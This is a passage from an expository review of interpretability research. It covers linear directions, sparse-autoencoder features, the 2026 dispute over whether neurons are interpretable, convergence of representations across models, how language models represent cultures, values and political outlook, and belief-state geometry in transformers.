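Even a model with a real map might not use it. A model that stores coordinates for Lyon and Warsaw could still rely on a remembered sentence to answer whether Lyon is west of Warsaw. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that a model does use its representation of dates. In the smallest model, they found a neuron that tracked release dates, and held it at various fixed values while the model completed statements that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for all three works. But they say they have barely begun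 to study how models use such representations. To show that Llama 2 uses its map to work out where places are relative to each other, someone would have to change a city's position in the activations and check that the model's answers about distances and neighbours changed to match.

### Subtracting two averages

Gurnee and Tegmark's result fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. In the usual form of the hypothesis, a model represents several concepts at once by adding their directions, and represents a concept more strongly by moving further along its direction. The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers found that if they took the word vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the result was closest to the vector for "queen".

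*Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) describes a simple way to find such a direction. A researcher writes pairs of passages that differ only in whether they express the concept, records the model's activations at the end of each passage, and subtracts the average for one set of passages from the average for the other.

Suppose that a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and that three passages about trees give (5, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Rewritten to be about something else, they give (1, 0), (2, −2) and (0, −1). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so the difference is

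(4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4).

This vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the tree direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The score of any passage is w·h, as with a linear probe. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, so their midpoint, 2.3, is a reasonable cut-off. A new passage with activations (3, 3) scores 4.2 and counts as about trees. Adding 5w to the activations (1, 0) gives (4, 4), which should make the model continue that passage as if it were about trees.

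The direction will include anything else that differs between the two sets of passages. If all the tree passages also mention gardens, w will partly be a direction for gardening. Researchers who look for directions for cultures and values face the same problem, and it is harder to write two passages that differ only in fairness.

### More concepts than dimensions

GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so it can hold at most 12,288 directions that are all at right angles to each other. GPT-3 can write about more people, places and plants than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

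With two dimensions, for example, a model could store "oak", "violin" and "Tuesday" as three directions 120 degrees apart. If a passage is only about oaks, the activation vector lies along the "oak" direction and scores 1 for "oak" and −0.5 for each of the others. If later layers ignore negative scores, only "oak" remains. But if a passage is about an oak violin, the "oak" and "violin" directions are added together, and each concept scores only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few of the stored concepts occur at once, as is true of most text.

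Concepts interfere with each other much less in a large space. Two directions chosen at random in 12,288 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. Small errors can still add up when many concepts are active, so fitting more concepts into the same space reduces accuracy.

### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the overlapping directions. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its first layer calculates a strength fᵢ for each entry and sets negative strengths to zero. Its second layer multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by that strength and adds everything up, along with a constant vector, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both layers to reduce the average of

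‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using entries, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise keep it small by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. If λ is 5, using an entry of length 1 at strength 2 adds a penalty of 10, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10. The meanings of the entries are not specified in advance. Researchers name each entry, usually called a feature, after looking at the text that activates it.

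In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature in the largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

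Other features responded to something more abstract than a name. One was active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in code in any of three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English prose. It also responded to other errors, such as dividing by zero. Raising the feature's activation made Claude report an error in correct code, and strongly lowering it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

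Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, whatever their names, including those that only call another function that adds. Templeton and colleagues forced it on while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. Bender and Koller had doubted that a model could learn from code alone what a program does. Claude learned from much more than code, but it had an internal state that corresponded to what a function does, and that state affected its answer.

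These features come closer to explicit representations than anything in the earlier experiments on ordinary text, because researchers can both read them and use them to change what the model writes. They are less direct evidence about GPT-3, because Anthropic had trained Claude 3 Sonnet further after text prediction and the model could also take images as input. Templeton and colleagues say the method works on the base model too.

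### What the dictionaries leave out

The dictionaries are far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. A concept usually had its own feature only if it was common enough in the text. They estimate that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, and the other 65 percent of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

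A missing feature doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City. Such combinations make it hard to say what counts as one concept. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random numbers and the loss doesn't determine a unique set of directions. The features therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices, and counting them does not give the number of concepts in the model.

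The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in Claude's activations, and the model could be using some of the rest. Readable features are also less impressive than they seem. Autoencoders, like probes, can find some even in networks with random weights, because those networks pass on structure already in the text.

Some concepts don't fit on a line at all. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. If Monday is day 0, a model could represent day k by the two numbers

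(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

If the days of the week lie on a circle, moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day, and Sunday is next to Monday. No single direction can do this, because the two ends of a line are far apart. According to an update in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, most methods could adapt to concepts with several dimensions, but it would be much more serious if concepts did not add and scale as hypothesized.

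In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports using gradient descent to find a direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how far the activations moved along it. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also reports finding two directions that each steered towards their own task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

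A defender of the hypothesis could object that Hewitt searched for unusual directions that the model never uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural, and that averages of activations are strange too. The experiments don't rule out that some directions behave linearly. But they are a reason for caution about the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because a feature's effect at ten times its highest natural value may be poor evidence of its effect at ordinary strengths.

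Switching off a feature that is already active avoids this problem, because Claude itself set the feature's strength. In one small test, Claude read that John wanted to be alone and had to complete "John feels". The two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted substantially over the past year from the long-term aim of decomposing whole models into interpretable parts to research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

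### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons had seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron in a transformer is a unit of the feed-forward network that produces one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, since many responded to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have such neurons without it. For example, the directions for its concepts could be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons.

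In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the circuit in an image classifier that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later layer retrieves it.

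The essay estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start by detecting one pattern and come to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

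A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Both the models and the tools have improved since then, but the new figure also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include steam engines and voyages in general. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against taking the number too precisely.

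Goodfire's later experiments are more systematic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They also report that some neurons are mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

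Anthropic's older results suggest the opposite. Templeton and colleagues found that, for 82 percent of the features they checked in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly sampled neurons were also harder to interpret than randomly sampled features. But these comparisons were based on what activates a neuron, which can be more complicated than the neuron's effect.

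In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a tool called the J-lens to examine what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Gospels. The program is called John the Ripper, and the fourth Gospel is John's. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

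Shone and Dunlap counted the unrelated concepts a neuron adds on a single occasion, while Cammarata's 90 percent comes from counting a neuron's functions across many texts. The "John" neuron also shows why a neuron with one clear function need not represent a thing in the world. A program and an apostle share only the name, so the neuron's function concerns the word.

A model with clear neurons could still be hard to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they examined raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss increase within 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000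 per token to about 286,000. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90 percent estimate itself.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream has far more to fit into its dimensions and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, a dictionary is useful for the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues used one, and neurons are worth reading directly. Turner, Wu and Batson are among those at Anthropic who still treat neurons as mixtures of concepts. Their *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) argues that even perfectly readable concepts would interfere with one another because they all pass through the residual stream.

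### Do different models find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that different models should share concepts with one another and with people. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* tested the match with people using Wikidata, a public database where volunteers record facts such as "an oak is a kind of tree". Researchers can give each Wikidata item a vector based on its recorded relations, then check whether items with nearby vectors are also close together in a language model. Across four families of models, larger and better models organised concepts more like Wikidata does.

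Wikidata is a better standard than a list of similar words because it records explicit relations. But people compiled it, often from facts that also appear in Wikipedia and other training text. The match shows that models learn how people organise knowledge. It doesn't show whether they would also learn concepts that people had never written about.

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, become more alike as they improve, because all the data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Henry explains that the relations among concepts should converge. Two models could store "oak" in different directions and still both place it closer to "beech" than to "violin". *MetaOthello* had shown an extreme case,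 in which two sets of directions differed by little more than a rotation.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of model. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of observations by predicting the representation of one from the other. JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if certain conditions hold. The main one is that the pairs group the same states of the world together. Two separate observations of one scene, such as a photograph and its caption, make a good pair.

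Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA with bad pairs, since it matches one part of a document with another. Bad pairs make a model use some of its dimensions for peculiarities of its medium, which for text would presumably include spelling and style, and no rotation can match these to anything in a picture. They say this explains why only very large language models resemble image models. According to Henry, training with good pairs took 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement. A text JEPA with 109 million weights also matched two image models, DINOv2 and CLIP, better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion weights.

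The small model had an advantage over GPT-3 because the choice of pairs already carried information about which observations belonged together. The proof also assumes that every state of the world produces a different observation. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real data lose information, and Gao pointed out that text loses a great deal. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), a reply from November, disputes that one such proof establishes anything when both members of each pair come from the same state.

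The experimental comparisons don't depend on the proof. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that they represent the world, because they learned from much the same text. Agreement with CLIP is somewhat better evidence, though CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so when a language model groups things as DINOv2 does, the two can't both have learned the grouping from text.

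## 2023 onwards: whether models represent cultures and human values

Researchers can check a probe for latitude against an atlas. For cultures and values, the closest equivalent is a survey of what people say they believe, and it is less clear what a model would need to contain to match the survey's results.

A language model may correctly answer that God is very important to most Jordanians without having an internal model of Jordanian culture. It may have stored that one fact, or the word "Jordan" may trigger a stereotype of Arab countries. With an internal model of the culture, it could also predict Jordanians' answers to unfamiliar questions, which of those questions they would disagree about, and how their opinions had changed since their parents' time. It would also use that internal model when a Jordanian asked for advice without naming the country.

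### Ten questions from the world's value surveys

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues gave five OpenAI models, including GPT-3, ten questions from large international surveys. The topics include happiness, trust in other people, national pride, abortion and the importance of God (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). Social scientists turn the survey answers into two scores that place each country on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance of diversity.

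Each model answered first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The table gives the average distance on the map between a model's answers and a country's real position.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Countries where naming helped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73 |
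| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71 |

When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers similar to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For most countries, naming the country moved GPT-3's answers slightly closer to that country's. The GPT-3 model was again text-davinci-002, not the base model. Tao and colleagues tested it with only one wording of the prompt because OpenAI withdrew it before they tried others.

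Some countries' results were far from the averages. Naming Jordan in the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43. The increase for Finland is hard to reconcile with a good internal model of Finnish values, and might come from a caricature of Finland. The improvement for Jordan may not require detailed knowledge of its values, because a language model that knew only roughly how religious and how rich each country is could probably place many of them fairly well.

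Other studies suggest that models understate the differences between countries and capture little of how countries change. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the real survey values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) put successive waves of the surveys on the same map and found that models represented differences between countries much better than changes within them.

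### Answers that depend on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such surveys may not measure anything stable. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions, and changed only whether the answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. These changes often shifted the average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between real countries. Tao and colleagues had averaged over ten wordings for the newer models, but those wordings varied only the description of the respondent.

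Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed a ranking when it had to choose between saving people from one country or another, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison among eleven countries. The conclusion therefore depended largely on the format of the question, though the ranking could still reflect a slight leaning that shows up only under a forced choice.

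These tests concerned models' own preferences. A model could have no stable opinions and still accurately represent what Nigerians think, so a third experiment is more relevant here. Khan and colleagues prompted the models to answer as people from fifteen countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as one country's answers were from another's. With an automatically optimised prompt that included worked examples, the ratio fell to 1.94. Much of the original error therefore came from the prompt rather than missing knowledge, but another country's answers would still, on average, have been a better guide than the model's.

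This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' result, because naming a country can improve a model's answers and still leave them poor. Ten answers describe little of a culture, whether they come from people or models, and Khan and colleagues warn about short surveys in general. When they grouped countries by only a few cultural dimensions, the groups hardly matched those based on all six, in both the human data and the models'.

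The language of a question has an equally inconsistent effect on a model's answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that political answers change with the language, but answers in two languages can differ widely on one topic and be similar on another. If asking in Chinese activated a coherent Chinese outlook, the answers should instead shift in a recognisable direction.

### Pumpkins in Japan

Models often have local knowledge that they don't use. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, but when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange". It answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in seven models in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Their questions offered an American answer and a local one, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They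 compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with English versions that began with "I live in Turkey" or a similar statement.

Stating the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points, and by as much as 68 for one model in Bengali. Starting the question with a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed most of the gap. The models evidently contained the information needed to give local answers. The American answer isn't always a mistake, since a question in French might come from Canada or Senegal.

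Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that would lead it to give local answers. They derived the direction from questions with and without a country stated, and added it to the activations while the model answered. The table gives the percentage of local answers.

| Questions | Language only | Plus direction from questions about names | Plus direction from all questions | Country stated |
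|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43 | 67 | 80 | 100 |
| First names | 61 | 75 | 74 | 91 |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 56 | 64 | 61 | 79 |
| CulturalBench (general cultural knowledge) | 75 | 77 | 77 | 86 |

A direction derived only from people's names also improved answers about cities, so it represents something more general than names. But it barely helped with CulturalBench, which is the closest of the four to a test of culture as a whole.

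Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the directions for every culture except Russia's and added the average to questions in Russian. Local answers rose from 55 to 69 percent. The average can't have contained facts about Russia, so it probably works like an instruction to use whatever local knowledge the model has. A similar improvement appeared when the options came from several cultures, so the average probably does more than steer the model away from American answers. It is a usable representation of where the reader lives, and the knowledge of Russia must be somewhere else in the model.

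Naming a country also made stories more stereotyped and more alike, whereas adding the direction kept most of their variety. The evidence on stereotyping is weaker because another language model judged it. Similarly, *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that tuning models to match a culture's answers pushed them towards majority opinions and away from minority ones. A model can get closer to a country's average by representing less of the disagreement within it.

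### Gods that models recognise but don't name

Another experiment seems to show the gap between knowledge and use even more clearly. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, listed mythological figures for 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions. They gave 18 open models sentences that stated a figure's name and role but not the tradition. A linear probe on the activations identified the tradition 79 percent of the time on average. Given a role and a tradition, the models chose the right name from ten options 67 percent of the time, but produced it themselves only 26 percent of the time.

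Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent cultural distinctions but lose them when generating an answer. The multiple-choice test supports this to some extent. But a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names got 60 percent right, so the activations added about 19 points. The two tasks also run in opposite directions, since the probe identifies the tradition from a name like "Jupiter", while the model has to produce the name from the tradition. Many people who know that Mielikki sounds Finnish couldn't name a Finnish forest goddess. When a model got a name wrong in all five phrasings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time, which looks more like guessing than like failing to output a name it had stored.

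The multiple-choice errors do show models substituting one culture for another. When models failed to pick the correct Roman figure, they chose its Greek counterpart 49 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers.

### Tracing cultural bias

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for this kind of substitution in models' activations using a method called CultureScope. When a model answers, for example, that Zakynthos is a popular holiday spot in Greece, CultureScope combines the activations for the answer's nouns and verbs and inserts them into a second prompt in place of a meaningless word. The second prompt gets the model to list cultural knowledge related to whatever replaces that word. After discarding irrelevant items, Yu and colleagues measured the share of one country's distinctive list that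 also appeared in another's, which they call the cultural flattening score.

In Llama 3.1, countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions. Knowledge associated with some less documented countries, such as Ethiopia and Algeria, also appeared in the lists for Iran or the United States, but not the reverse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to represent the less documented countries through the others. The one-way overlap could also come from list length, since a longer list will contain more of the other countries' items even if the model learned about each country separately. The overlap within regions could also reflect the foods and games that neighbouring countries share.

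The bias was hardly visible in Llama's multiple-choice answers. Llama chose the wrong option from a well-documented country 19 percent of the time, and each of the other two wrong options 18 percent of the time. When it made mistakes, however, it attended more to options from well-documented countries. Countries with few written sources showed less flattening, probably because the model had learned too little about them to confuse them with anything.

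*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026) identified neurons that contribute to answers about culture. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30 percent but hardly affected scores on tests of general language understanding. The neurons for one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu) found features that stayed selective for a culture when the wording or the type of task changed. Both results suggest that models organise some of their knowledge by culture, and they are stronger evidence than survey answers that change with the order of the options. But a model could store facts about a culture's foods, names and holidays without representing how its people think.

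### A direction for political outlook

The best evidence that models represent an outlook comes from American politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They then trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The best probes accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores for politicians they weren't trained on, and more complex probes did no better.

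Knowing only each politician's party would be enough to get much of this right, and the scores were probably in the training data. Kim and colleagues therefore tried the same probes while the models wrote as each of 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The probes had not been trained on news outlets, so the models must represent the slant of politicians and newspapers in a similar way.

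The direction also affected what the models wrote. Kim and colleagues added different amounts of it while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. The correlation between the amount and the essays' slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was strongest for immigration and abortion, and it also appeared when Llama 2 wrote about two events from after its training data ended. Larger amounts made the text incoherent.

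This comes close to an explicit representation of political outlook, which is useful for predicting text. American politicians' positions on many issues are correlated, so a single number helps predict what a politician will say about most of them. In Wentworth's terms, the left–right axis is a plausible natural abstraction. But it is specific to one country's politics and can't describe someone who wants both high taxes and a ban on abortion. For similar reasons, *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to find separate directions for several political dimensions.

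### Moral concepts and the 2020 forecast

Directions for moral concepts are harder to interpret. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes for six "moral foundations", categories from psychology such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learns to distinguish sentences that involve one foundation from matched neutral sentences. The fairness category also covers cheating, so its probe could find a direction for whether a sentence is about fairness rather than whether anyone acted fairly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether such directions have a causal role by adding them to the residual stream. This can show that a model uses a direction, but the direction might still represent the topic of fairness rather than a judgment that something is fair.

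In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu extracted small subspaces of activations that encode how models distinguish right from wrong. They argue that this encoding conflicts with models' ability to infer the norms of different cultures. If so, what a model represents as "right" may be closer to one culture's view than to a neutral summary of what people everywhere think is right, and that view then interferes when the model infers another culture's norms.

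The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes Wentworth's 2020 forecast of a simple embedding of human values. Researchers have found simple directions for some things that people value or disagree about, but nobody has found one for what people value overall. Ramezani and Xu's result also fits Wentworth's later doubt that values are natural abstractions.

His worry that a system may model the labellers instead of the koalas applies here too. DW-NOMINATE scores summarise votes, people label the sentences in moral datasets, and surveys record what people tell an interviewer. A representation of how people vote, label and answer may be enough to predict text, because that is what people write down.

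### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Whether a model represents what people value is a separate question from whether those values guide what it does. An anthropologist can explain a taboo without feeling bound by it. Similarly, a base model needs to represent both outlooks to predict both sides of an argument about abortion, but it doesn't need to favour either.

Recent models are often better at knowing which cultures a norm applies to than at acting on that knowledge. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested both abilities in 21 leading models, using simulated conversations for the second. Even models that classified the norms almost perfectly gave harmful responses in more than 40 percent of the conversations. GPT-5.5 judged the responses, and its judgements may differ from those of people from the cultures concerned, but the gap between classification and behaviour is large.

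A similar gap appears inside models. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models norms that contradicted a country's own and used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represented the decision to resist the norm. In Qwen, a few features represented most of this decision, while in Llama and Gemma it was spread over many directions. The features predicted a model's response far better than they controlled it, so they may mostly reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model.

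### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to treat language models as agents with a point of view. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, compares them to libraries, languages and markets.

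This view explains much of the evidence well. If a model passes on what people wrote, its default answers should resemble those of the people who wrote most of its training text, and it should know little about cultures that left few written sources. Its answers to surveys may also be unstable, because surveys assume that the respondent has opinions, and a model would have no more stable opinions of its own than a library does.

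But the view is mainly about what language models are for and whether they are agents, and it leaves open how they store what they pass on. A library keeps each book as its author wrote it, whereas Llama 2 has a common direction for the political slant of senators and newspapers, and that direction affects its essays about events that none of its training text described. Retrieving stored passages can't easily explain this. The view is compatible with models having such internal representations, and James Evans, another of the four, also co-wrote both the study of political directions and the study of green pumpkins.

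## 2024 onwards: what prediction requires in theory

Any perfect predictor, even a giant look-up table, must distinguish contexts that lead to different continuations. Well before GPT-3, theorists had worked out exactly which distinctions such a predictor needs to make. Since 2024, researchers have compared those distinctions with the activations of trained networks.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

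A belief state is a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the whole future. The term doesn't imply that a network believes anything. For example, suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. Someone who starts reading partway through sees only the bits and has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. The probabilities the reader gives to the three states make up a belief state.

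Each new bit changes the belief. Let η be the list of probabilities before the bit x arrives. Let T be a grid of numbers for that bit, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. Then

new η = ηT ÷ (the sum of the entries in ηT).

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, the random bit does so half the time, and the fixed 0 never does. The 1 was therefore twice as likely to come from the fixed 1 as from the random bit, so the next bit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, it was either the random bit (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or the fixed 0 (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), so after "10" the reader expects the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 with equal probability. After "01", the reader can be certain that the random bit comes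 next, because only the fixed 0 followed by the fixed 1 can produce that pair.

| Bits so far | Belief (fixed 0, fixed 1, random) | Chance that the next bit is 1 | If the next bit is 0, chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In all three cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that treated the cases alike would still do badly one bit later, because a 1 must follow "100" and a 0 must follow "010". To predict every token well, a predictor therefore has to keep information that does not yet affect its prediction of the next token.

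The example comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which draws on computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. One of its results is that predicting a sequence can be more complicated than generating it. Here, the machine needs only three states to generate the sequence, but a reader predicting it can pass through seven different beliefs about which state the machine is in.

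### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden processes like this one, then looked for the belief states in the transformers' activations. Their first process had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore gave the researchers a specific shape to look for before they examined the network.

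They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so fitting alone could not have produced the fractal.

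In that process, however, the distances between beliefs largely match the distances between next-token forecasts, so the network might have stored only the forecasts. Shai and colleagues' second process can distinguish these possibilities because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token forecast. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This time the belief geometry appeared in the combined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's belief states matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

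The transformer had kept distinctions that didn't matter yet, as Othello-GPT did with discs in far corners. But these processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the network used its belief states. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly, even though a linear map can't recover the belief geometry from it. So perfect prediction does not require the linear form, though training tends to produce it.

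### What the final vector can leave out

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect next-token predictor's final vector, the one it converts into probabilities, need not be a belief state. Theorem 3 uses two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can produce the same final vector after A as after B. That vector is not enough to predict the third letter. The model can still predict it correctly because, when it reaches C, its attention heads can retrieve information about the first letter.

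*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer doesn't have to compress the past into a summary at each position, because it can look up earlier tokens. A recurrent network carries one running state forward and can't look back, so to predict perfectly, its state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

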